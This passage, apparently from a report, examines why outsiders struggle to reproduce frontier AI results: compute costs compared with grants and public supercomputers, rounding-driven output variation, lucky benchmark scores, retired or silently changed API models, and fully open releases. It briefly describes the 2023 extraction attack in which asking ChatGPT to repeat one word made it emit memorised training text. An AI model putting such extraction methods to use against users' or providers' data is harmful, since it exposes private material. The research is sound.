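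The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Compute for the median researcher's agents cost a tenth of that at August's rate and two-fifths at October's. The heaviest users' agents nominally cost almost four times as much.

OpenAI doesn't pay API prices for its own models. In 2025 its cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running its products, was 57% of revenue. At that rate, usage priced at $600,000 would cost the company about $340,000. The real figure could well be lower, because the 57% includes the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free. But running agents also ties up chips for which OpenAI has plenty of other uses. When new security rules restricted work on its Astra model in August, the number of chips allocated to Astra in one group of training workloads fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models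 took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

Outsiders have to pay the API price. A nonprofit researcher who wanted as much help from agents as the median OpenAI researcher had in October would need another $600,000 a year, unless a subscription or donated credits covered it. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that big inference budgets and early access to new models could widen the leading companies' lead. These companies also have an advantage in checking their own work, because their staff can examine a model with more help from agents than outside critics can afford.

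The value of that help is harder to judge. OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, so the answer mostly shows that these people value agents highly. In October the agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In the six months to July, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A university team with few agents would be slower but could still get work done.

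### What a university grant buys

Academic budgets are much smaller. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American computer science, has long offered small research grants of up to $600,000 over three years. Its graduate fellowship pays a stipend of $37,000 a year. The median OpenAI researcher's agents would have used up that amount in about 15 working days in October.

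Suppose a professor wins one of these grants to study whether a company's training method works as described, and two doctoral students do the work. With tuition, health insurance and the university's overhead, each student costs perhaps $90,000 a year, so the two cost $540,000 over the three years, which leaves $60,000 for compute. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 30,000 hours on an H100, enough for about 2.7×10²² operations at 25% utilisation.

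A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is small by the standards of the leading companies, would take 37 times as much compute as the grant pays for, and a run of 10²⁶ would take 3,700 times as much. Even if the professor hired nobody and spent the whole $600,000 on chips, it would cover only about a quarter of the smaller run. The grant provides 11 cents for compute for every dollar it provides for staff, while MiniMax and Z.ai spent more than $2.50.

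The same $60,000 would cover the first round of Princeton's agent leaderboard, which tested finished models and cost $40,000. It would also pay for a dozen training runs of about 2×10²¹ FLOP, enough to compare two recipes at a small scale with several random starting points each. The students could learn whether the method helps small models, but they couldn't confirm the company's result at full size.

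Grant rules can also make rented computing a bad deal. Many American universities charge overhead on cloud services but not on equipment, which encourages professors to buy a few chips and keep them for years, and those chips are often old. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about the computing available to them. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three or less out of five, and only about one in ten had access to H100s, then the standard chip for large training runs. The sample was small, and people who feel short of chips may have been more likely to respond.

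Khandelwal and colleagues also tested what such researchers can do with the chips they have. Pythia-1B's developers had trained it on 64 chips for three days. With a more efficient setup, four newer chips could repeat the run in 18 days, using less than half as many chip-days. Savings of this size help researchers working on small models but barely reduce the 3,700-fold gap at the frontier.

### Public computers

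Governments have tried to close the gap by building computers that researchers can use for free. The biggest have thousands of modern chips and could complete runs far beyond any university's own cluster. Princeton, which is well equipped by academic standards, announced a cluster of 300 H100s in 2024. Isambard-AI, a British machine in Bristol that opened fully in 2025 at a cost of £225 million, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. JUPITER, in Germany, belongs to the European Union's EuroHPC programme and has about 24,000. A GH200 is roughly as fast as an H100, so the same formula gives the time each machine would need if it did nothing else:

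| Machine | Chips | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton cluster | 300 | 5 months | 43 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 9 days | 2.4 years |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 2 days | 6 months |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours. JUPITER, Europe's largest public supercomputer, could in principle repeat this run, one of the biggest known, but doing so would occupy the whole machine for 14 months, during which no other scientist could use it.

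Nobody gets the whole machine for long. Researchers apply for a share, reviewers judge the proposals, and climate scientists and physicists compete for the same time. EuroHPC's scheme for companies, mainly small firms and start-ups, began in 2025 with one tier of up to 5,000 chip-hours, another of up to 50,000, and a third for larger projects that go through fuller review. Fifty thousand chip-hours is about 4% of what a 10²⁴-operation training run needs. Britain's entry-level route to Isambard-AI and its sister machine in Cambridge has offered up to 10,000 chip-hours. These amounts are generous for testing models or training small ones. The British government has also promised priority access to the national machines to its AI Security Institute, which tests the leading companies' models. It plans to expand the machines' capacity twentyfold by 2030.

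The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF has run as a pilot since January 2024, gives American researchers time on existing government supercomputers rather than on a single large computer. It also offers cloud credits and model access donated by companies. Its first call for proposals focused on safe and trustworthy AI. Some of the donors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build the models that outsiders would want to check. This creates an awkward position for researchers who plan to publish unflattering results and apply again.

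The task force that designed NAIRR asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every 24 days in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic's spending also covers running a chatbot service, which most scientists don't want to do, but it shows how little the full plan would have helped anyone hoping to repeat the largest training runs.

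California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. A September 2025 state law provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, and calls for a report by January 2027. These provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them.

More public chips would help most with runs of around 10²⁴ FLOP, which fit comfortably on a machine like Isambard-AI. For these runs, allocation rules could be a bigger problem than the number of chips. Review panels usually reward new ideas, and they may see spending a million chip-hours to repeat somebody else's work as a poor use of the machine. Reserving a share of machine time for reproduction would avoid this problem and take up little capacity, since nine days is about 2.4% of Isambard-AI's year.

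### Are people the scarcer resource?

The focus on chips is arguably misplaced. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies have also hired away many professors. If the people able to check frontier models work for the companies that build them, a public cluster could have few qualified people to use it for such checks.

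A survey of researchers gives some support to this view. For *"The Main Resource is the Human"*, Musser and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. When asked what they would do with a larger budget, more of them put hiring first than compute, though heavy users of compute worried about it more than others did. But the survey asked about respondents' own projects, and most researchers choose projects they can afford, so someone who gave up on large training runs years ago may truthfully report no shortage of compute.

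Whether chips or researchers cost more depends on the size of the training run. Five researchers at OpenAI's average stock pay would cost at least $7.5 million a year. At $2 per chip-hour, the same money buys about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. If a reproduction takes five such people a year, the chips cost more than the people only for runs larger than this. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the chips would cost 30 times as much as the people. With five doctoral students at $90,000 each, the two costs are equal at about 2×10²³ FLOP. The objection that people are the scarce resource is therefore strong for small and medium runs but weak at the frontier.

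The companies with the most compute can justify the highest pay, because they save the most when a researcher makes that compute more productive. A 1% improvement would save Anthropic nearly $100 million a quarter at its third-quarter rate of spending, so a salary in the millions can be worth paying. The same improvement at a university with 300 chips would save very little. Companies with the most compute can also offer researchers experiments that universities can't run. More public compute might keep some people in academia, but universities still wouldn't match the companies' salaries.

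Others doubt that outsiders need so much compute. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training text word for word. Asking the model to repeat a single word endlessly could make it break off and emit memorised material. They made this serious discovery about a commercial product cheaply, but many of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the experiment still drew on the expertise of a leading laboratory.

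A capable student with a few thousand dollars can do valuable work on most tests of finished models. Such inexpensive work is good at finding faults, but much less useful for checking claims about how a company trained a model. Once the training recipe is public, compute is the main barrier to checking those claims, especially for larger models.

Agents may change that last calculation. One student who used agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher did in October would spend the whole $600,000 grant in a year, leaving nothing for the student's stipend. A subscription at about $220 a month would provide some of the same help for under $8,000 over the three years.

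## Why published results often cannot be obtained again

Someone with the money and skill to rerun a company's test may still get a different score. The same model can produce different words on another chip, or the same chip at a busier time of day. The published score may have been lucky. The company may also have changed the model since then, or withdrawn it. An outsider can often deal with varying output and lucky scores by paying for more computing, but only the company can restore a closed model it has withdrawn.

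### Rounding errors that change a model's words

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the engineer Horace He summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

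The number formats that models use are binary but round in the same way. BF16, the usual choice for running a model, keeps the equivalent of two or three decimal digits. FP32 keeps about seven but uses twice as much memory.

The software that runs a model normally picks each next token at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness it allows. Many testers set the temperature to zero so that the software always takes the token with the highest score, which should give the same answer to the same question every time. But a tiny rounding error can reverse the order of two tokens with almost the same score, and because each token depends on the ones before it, everything after that point may differ. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have"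 led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run of the same model on the same question.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of additions changes from one run to the next mainly because the number of requests the server is handling changes. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the chip. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals, which changes the order. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common explanation is that a chip's many cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found this incomplete, because a chip that repeated the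 same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

The company tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs shared the same first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and further splits followed. The company then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, with "batch-invariant" versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

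Outputs can vary between runs even when batch size stays the same. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one request at a time on an H100 and still got different texts from repeated runs. At the 280th token, one score had dropped from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough for another token to rank first. The variation disappeared when they switched off one of Nvidia's standard software components.

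### How much the scores move

An answer can change in wording without changing the score, since "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by testing four small models at temperature zero in 12 setups. The setups covered every combination of two types of chip, two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The tests included AIME'24, which has 30 questions from a hard American mathematics competition, and MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems. They calculated the standard deviation of each model's score across the 12 setups, in percentage points.

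| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

FP16 takes up as much memory as BF16 but keeps slightly more digits. The DeepSeek model's results vary more because it reasons at length before answering, which gives a small error more time to grow. The length of its AIME answers also varied between setups, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

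On a test of 30 questions, the 9-point figure amounts to fewer than three answers. On MATH500, over 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers diverged in wording when it ran in BF16, but the score moved by only about a point. Rounding is therefore a serious problem for anyone who needs the same text again or relies on a very short test, but mostly a minor one for a score on several hundred questions. Yuan and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion weights, and larger models could behave differently.

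The choice of software can make a bigger difference. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared popular programs for running models and found that the same model's scores could differ by several points between programs. Llama 3.1 8B scored ten points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in Ollama than in the reference software. The ranking of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons, which is unsurprising because their scores were far apart. Outsiders can probably tolerate such gaps if they only want to know which of two models is better, but to check a company's exact score they need to know what software the company used.

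### What repeatable output costs

Fixing the order of additions slows a model down, by an amount that varies widely with the method. On Thinking Machines Lab's test server, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that the batch-invariant kernel for matrix multiplication was 63% slower than the standard one. When one request that needed a repeatable answer was added to a batch of ten ordinary ones, the throughput of the whole batch fell by 56%.

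Newer methods slow responses much less. Qi and colleagues keep the standard kernels but fix the shape of the batch, padding short requests with blanks so that the chip always does the same calculation. With ordinary batching, only about 53% of their paired runs gave the same text when the other requests in the batch changed. With the fixed shape, all of them did, and response time rose by less than 1%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports an increase of about 1.8% for custom kernels on one family of Nvidia chips. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, so outsiders no longer have to build their own.

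Even the slow methods are practical for testing, because an outsider who needs a few thousand answers can wait, while a company with millions of customers can't easily accept a model that runs at half speed.

These guarantees hold only for one fixed combination of chips, software and settings. Someone using different chips may get text that is just as repeatable but differs from the company's. Calculating in FP32 helps because its rounding errors are too small to reverse most near-ties. It cut the share of MATH500 answers that diverged across Yuan and colleagues' 12 setups from over 90% to 2.2%, but it doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) presents a method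 that makes the outputs of different number formats more similar, though not identical, and adds less than 4% to running time.

Anyone who has downloaded a model can use these methods, but API customers cannot, because the company running the server chooses its kernels, batches and number format.

### Rounding errors in training

Rounding also affects training, where the consequences can be worse than a few changed words. To adjust the weights, the software works backwards through the network, and the cores often do add to a shared total in whatever order they finish during this step. Two runs with the same data, code and random numbers can therefore end with different weights. Developers can avoid this, but according to Thinking Machines Lab, one common way of doing so in attention, a part of the network, takes 40% more operations.

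Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because one program typically generates the model's attempts at a task while another updates the weights, and the two round numbers differently. The model being updated therefore differs slightly from the one that made the attempts. In the company's experiment with an 8-billion-weight model, the rewards collapsed partway through training. They did not collapse when the researchers added a statistical correction or made the two programs produce bit-for-bit identical results. An outsider who repeats a sound recipe with slightly different software could end up with a failed model and wrongly conclude that the recipe doesn't work.

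### Lucky scores on short tests

Most tests of reasoning models use a temperature above zero, so the answers vary by design. The software generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed, and a different seed gives different answers. Publishing the seed helps only if everything else is identical, including how numbers are rounded.

How much luck a score contains depends mainly on the number of questions. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

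standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.25 ÷ 30), or about 9 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so a 7-point lead over another model means two more correct answers.

Rerunning the test averages out variation between the model's attempts, but doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each question, averaging ten runs would reduce the error from 9 points to about 3. If it always solved the same 15 questions and always failed the other 15, it would score exactly 50% on every run, and rerunning the test would add little information about how it would do on next year's exam. Real models fall between these extremes. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language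 Model Reasoning*, ran a small DeepSeek model on AIME'24 with ten seeds and found an average score of 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If all the questions had been equally hard for the model, the standard deviation would have been 8.3 points.

They also tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores on short tests could vary by as much as 15 points. Changing the temperature could move a score by a similar amount. Running the same test on five computing clusters produced differences of up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Switching from one testing program to another left one model's score unchanged at 26.6% but lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. They recommend using at least ten seeds for tests this short and publishing the code, prompts and outputs.

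### Which improvements survived a second test

Luck distorts published results most when people publish only their best ones. If somebody runs the unmodified DeepSeek model 20 times, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and reports the highest score, that score will on average be about 9 points too high. This can happen without anyone cheating. If 20 teams each make a useless change to the model and test it once, the luckiest team will see what looks like a solid improvement, and the other 19 will probably publish nothing.

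Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions. Several teams had applied more reinforcement learning to the small DeepSeek model, and one had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for its three OpenRS models. When retested, these scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, against 28.7% for the original DeepSeek model. With ten runs per model, the standard error of these differences is between two and three points, so the gains could easily be zero. DeepScaleR, which started from the same DeepSeek model, scored 37.0%. Its gain of 8.3 points is about three times its standard error, and Hochlehnert and colleagues accept it as real.

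Some gains appeared on one exam but not on the next. Oat-Zero, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, raised the score from 20.7% to 28.0% on the 2024 exam, but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on the 2025 exam. An outsider could reproduce the 2024 result and still fail to replicate the finding that the method improves mathematical reasoning. Supervised training on worked solutions from stronger models did better on both exams. OpenThinker scored 30.5% and 26.0%, while the comparable Qwen model scored 12.3% and 7.3%.

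The retest weakens many individual claims about which variant of reinforcement learning works best, but it is not evidence against the method in general. The retested models were small, and the OpenRS team started from a model that had already learned to reason by distillation from a much larger one, which may have left little to gain. The laboratories that built their own reasoning models after OpenAI's o1 had already shown that reinforcement learning works at larger scale. Thinking Machines Lab's later experiment suggests that comparisons between variants could also be unreliable because a mismatch in rounding could make a good variant look bad.

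Better research habits would remove much of this luck without help from AI companies. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams point out that many publication venues have no rules or guidance on sample size, even though AI researchers can usually collect more data without recruiting volunteers. They also want researchers to register their predictions before an experiment and to publish failures. Registration would be awkward for exploratory work, which makes up a lot of AI research, but it would suit a planned attempt to reproduce another researcher's result.

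### Models that disappear

In August 2021, OpenAI released Codex, a model that turned written instructions into computer code. In March 2023, the company announced that it would discontinue the model. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) reports that nearly a hundred papers had relied on Codex by then. Without the model's weights, anyone who wanted to rerun those studies depended on OpenAI's willingness to provide access, even if they had careful records of the prompts, seeds and settings.

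Companies still retire models routinely, since old ones occupy chips that could run newer ones. Blankvoort mentions Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model that some researchers had used to grade other models' answers. When a grader is retired, studies that used it to evaluate other models can't be reproduced. Anthropic has promised developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a released model, which is less time than many journals take to review a paper. In November 2025 it also promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. Researchers could in principle check a result later using those weights, but only if Anthropic runs the model for them. Researchers who use open-weight models avoid the problem by keeping a copy.

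### Models that change under the same name

Companies often offer a dated version of a model through the API, which implies that it will stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Along with the model's answer, some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to them. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider) and asked for one token in reply. The log probabilities varied slightly from hour to hour because of rounding, so the researchers compared the average over 24 requests with the average over the next 24, and flagged a change only if the gap was far outside that endpoint's normal range.

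The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which most of the ten providers were running for customers. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where the average rate would have produced about six. The providers did not include Anthropic or Google. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

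With this method, hourly checks of one endpoint cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices and can detect a single step of further training. The method cannot distinguish a new model from a new chip or a software update. It works only where the API returns log probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints did on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Providers can also make the method harder to use, intentionally or not. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which raised the cost of one-token checks.

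Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model without using log probabilities. They send an API many very short prompts, three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one answer. On these prompts two tokens are practically tied, the same condition that causes trouble elsewhere. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the two answers stops appearing. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. At one of these, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many weights. The company had noted this in its public changelog, but a researcher who missed the note would have continued to publish results under the old name.

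Some changes are accidental. The same paper notes that faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse in 2025 and went unidentified for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anyone who tested the model in those weeks could have obtained a score that was accurate at the time but that nobody could reproduce later.

### The same weights at different hosts

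Many companies rent out access to the same open-weight models, and researchers who lack the chips for a large model often use one of them. The hosts may store the weights with fewer digits to save money, which engineers call quantization, or they may simply make mistakes in the setup. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares a host's answers with those of the original weights. It collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both sources. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token, and the test then calculates

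distance = average similarity within the host's answers + average similarity within the original's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both groups of answers come from the same model, two answers from different groups are as alike as two from the same group, and the distance is close to zero. To see how large a distance chance alone can produce, the researchers repeat the calculation many times with two groups of answers from the original model.

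In trials with deliberately altered models, the test had a median detection rate of 77%. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some were further from the original than a completely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Prices have dropped since then, and *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit of 104 endpoints that cost $7.20 in total.

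A positive result doesn't prove that a host has cheated. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) traces one apparent difference to a missing space at the start of each answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that ordinary software differences can also produce a positive result. It also shows that the test can miss real substitutions, especially if a host swaps the model for only a random share of requests.

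Differences between hosts of the same model can be large enough to spoil a study. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) finds that accuracy on harder tasks varied by tens of percentage points between hosts, and price by up to 8.8 times. Higher prices did not reliably bring better answers. A score for an open-weight model therefore means little unless it is reported with the host and the date, and preferably the number format. An outsider can avoid this problem by renting chips and running the weights directly, which costs more than an API for a handful of questions but leaves no doubt about which model answered.

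### Leaderboard entries that nobody else can use

Sometimes the public never had access to the model behind a score. On Chatbot Arena, for years the best-known ranking of chatbots, users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Each model's rating is computed from these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several private variants before a release and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

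Picking the best of many variants inflates the score just as picking the best of many runs does. If all 27 variants had been equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high on average. The variants presumably differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead would have been real. The large companies also benefited from the data they collected from users' questions and votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the arena's data, and that training on even a limited amount of it could raise a model's score on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms. Such a model has partly learned what arena users like, which may not be what other customers need.

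The high LMArena rating that Meta advertised for Llama 4 Maverick was earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta released the weights of a different version, which ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. Outsiders could not reproduce the advertised rating with the released weights, even if they controlled for rounding differences and ran the model with many random seeds, because only Meta had the experimental version.

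## What fully open models let outsiders check

Few developers publish the training data, code, logs and checkpoints that outsiders need to check how a model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe. Fully open models come mainly from nonprofits and public institutions, and they are weaker than the best commercial models.

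Several projects released more than weights in 2022 and 2023. The international collaboration BigScience trained BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, on a French public supercomputer and published its code, its checkpoints and much of its data. Meta kept a public logbook for OPT-175B, its attempt to match OpenAI's GPT-3, and reported at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the same text in the same order, so researchers could compare models that differed only in size. *OLMo* (2024), the first paper on the Allen Institute's (Ai2's) own models, named Pythia and BLOOM as the most open models before it. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, however, the largest Pythia model does about as well as random guessing on MMLU, a common multiple-choice exam.

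### Size and cost

The main fully open models today are Ai2's Olmo family, Apertus and Marin. Two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the country's national supercomputing centre. Marin began at Stanford University in 2024, and a nonprofit called Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Some newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights on each token, so only those active weights count. The table applies this rule and then the earlier cost formula, assuming 25% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour.

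| Model | Weights | Training tokens | FLOP | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1×10²⁴ | $2.4 million |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10²⁴ | $14 million |
| Marin 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2×10²⁴ | $2.8 million |
| Marin Snowball (October 2026) | 67 billion, 2 billion active | 10 trillion | 1.2×10²³ | $270,000 |
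| Marin 535B (November 2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.5×10²⁴ | $5.6 million |
| Olmicro 2.7B (November 2026) | 2.7 billion | 5.3 trillion | 8.5×10²² | $190,000 |

Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training their model, Olmo 3, at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100s. That figure includes nine days of post-training but not the research behind the recipe. Marin 535B's training run used 768 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips for about 80 days. That is roughly 1.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at late November's price for the similar B200. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

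### What each part of a release adds

If a developer publishes the training data as well as the weights, outsiders can search it for a benchmark's questions or for pages from a particular newspaper. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, claim that they left out websites whose owners had disallowed AI crawlers. They also applied the owners' January 2025 preferences to older copies of the web. A site owner who doubts this can rebuild the data with the published scripts and look for the site's pages, as long as the public datasets that the scripts use stay online.

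The code matters because papers leave out details that can decide whether a training run succeeds. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a small test run in which the team varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, for one part of the network. At the planned rate, the largest jump in the size of the corrections was about 6 times the median. Raising the rate by 20% increased that to 60 times, and raising it by 40% increased it to 700 times. The team changed the method for that part of the network before the big run. Someone rebuilding the model from a short description could easily choose a setting that looks harmless but causes the full-length run to fail.

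Public training logs also let outsiders see what failed. Marin's 32-billion-weight model trained normally for about 70,000 steps apart from some spikes in its loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text, but then the spikes got worse. The team tried limiting the size of each step, rebuilding the optimiser's records and switching to another optimiser, and none of these worked. The spikes vanished after the team changed the network's design to rescale some of the numbers inside its attention layers. A finished paper might have mentioned only the final design. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a single researcher kept the run going most days, so a public log like this doesn't require a large staff.

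Checkpoints let an outsider test whether the published data and code produced the model, without paying for the whole run. For example, an outsider could start from a checkpoint of Olmo 3 32B, train it for 1,000 steps on the listed data and compare the result with the developer's weights at that point. Each step covers about 8 million tokens, and one chip processes 1,960 tokens a second, so this takes about 1,100 chip-hours, or $2,300. Rounding would prevent an exact match, but a different dataset should produce a much larger difference. The test covers only the steps that the outsider repeats.

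Checkpoints also help outsiders find the stage at which a behaviour appeared. For example, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses six Olmo models, each saved before post-training and after its successive stages, and records the exact version of every file.

### A contaminated test

Marin's retrospective on the 32B model also describes an embarrassing mistake. After a final stage of training, the model did well on most tests but scored 54.7% on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, about 22 points below the weakest comparable model. The team investigated and found GSM8K's test questions in the training data. An earlier fix had removed them from the source, but the cluster still held an old copy.

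Training on test questions normally raises a model's score on that test. In this case, the training data presented the questions in a different format from the standard test, and the developers think this led the model to treat the standard format as wrong. They went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the stage with cleaner mathematics data, and the score rose to 69.1%. They also changed how they shuffled the data, so removing the test questions may not explain the whole improvement.

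An outsider with just the weights would have seen a strangely low score and had to guess at the cause. Marin's own staff found this error, but anyone can now follow their steps and dispute the explanation.

Marin has since done something similar for post-training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes a public map of more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, with the data, code and experiments for each. The released version descends from a line of 14 of them. Outsiders can see how many candidates the team tried before choosing one, and allow for the role of luck in picking the best. Nobody outside Meta could do this for the 27 private variants that preceded Llama 4.

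### Studies that needed the training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool, built by Ai2, that links a model's answers to its training text. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps the ones least likely to match by chance, and displays the documents that contain them. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in a few seconds. In one example, a calculation in the model's answer to a competition problem was also in its training data. A match proves that the text was in the training data but not that it caused the answer, and the tool misses anything the model has rephrased.

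For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained Pythia models to find out how much training results depend on chance. They trained five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, nine more times each with different random seeds. The runs learned in much the same way, except for a few outliers with sudden jumps in loss. Outsiders couldn't have done this study on a commercial model without the company's data, and at 10²⁴ FLOP per run, the 45 runs would have cost about $100 million.

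Hernández-Cano and colleagues studied memorisation by controlling how often a passage appeared in training. They trained Apertus with the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens of each passage out of the scoring, so the model is never trained to predict the whole passage. They report that this prevented the model from reciting passages even when they had appeared 128 times in training, though they also document failures. Researchers who extract text from a closed model can show that it memorised a passage, but they don't know how often that passage appeared in training or how many others the model did not retain.

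### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1 without its data

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with a paper that outlined the training. It did not release the training problems, the worked solutions or the training code. Without these, nobody could reproduce R1 in the strict sense, so several groups tried to replicate the paper's main findings.

The most surprising finding concerned R1-Zero, a preliminary version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem. A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and then calculates

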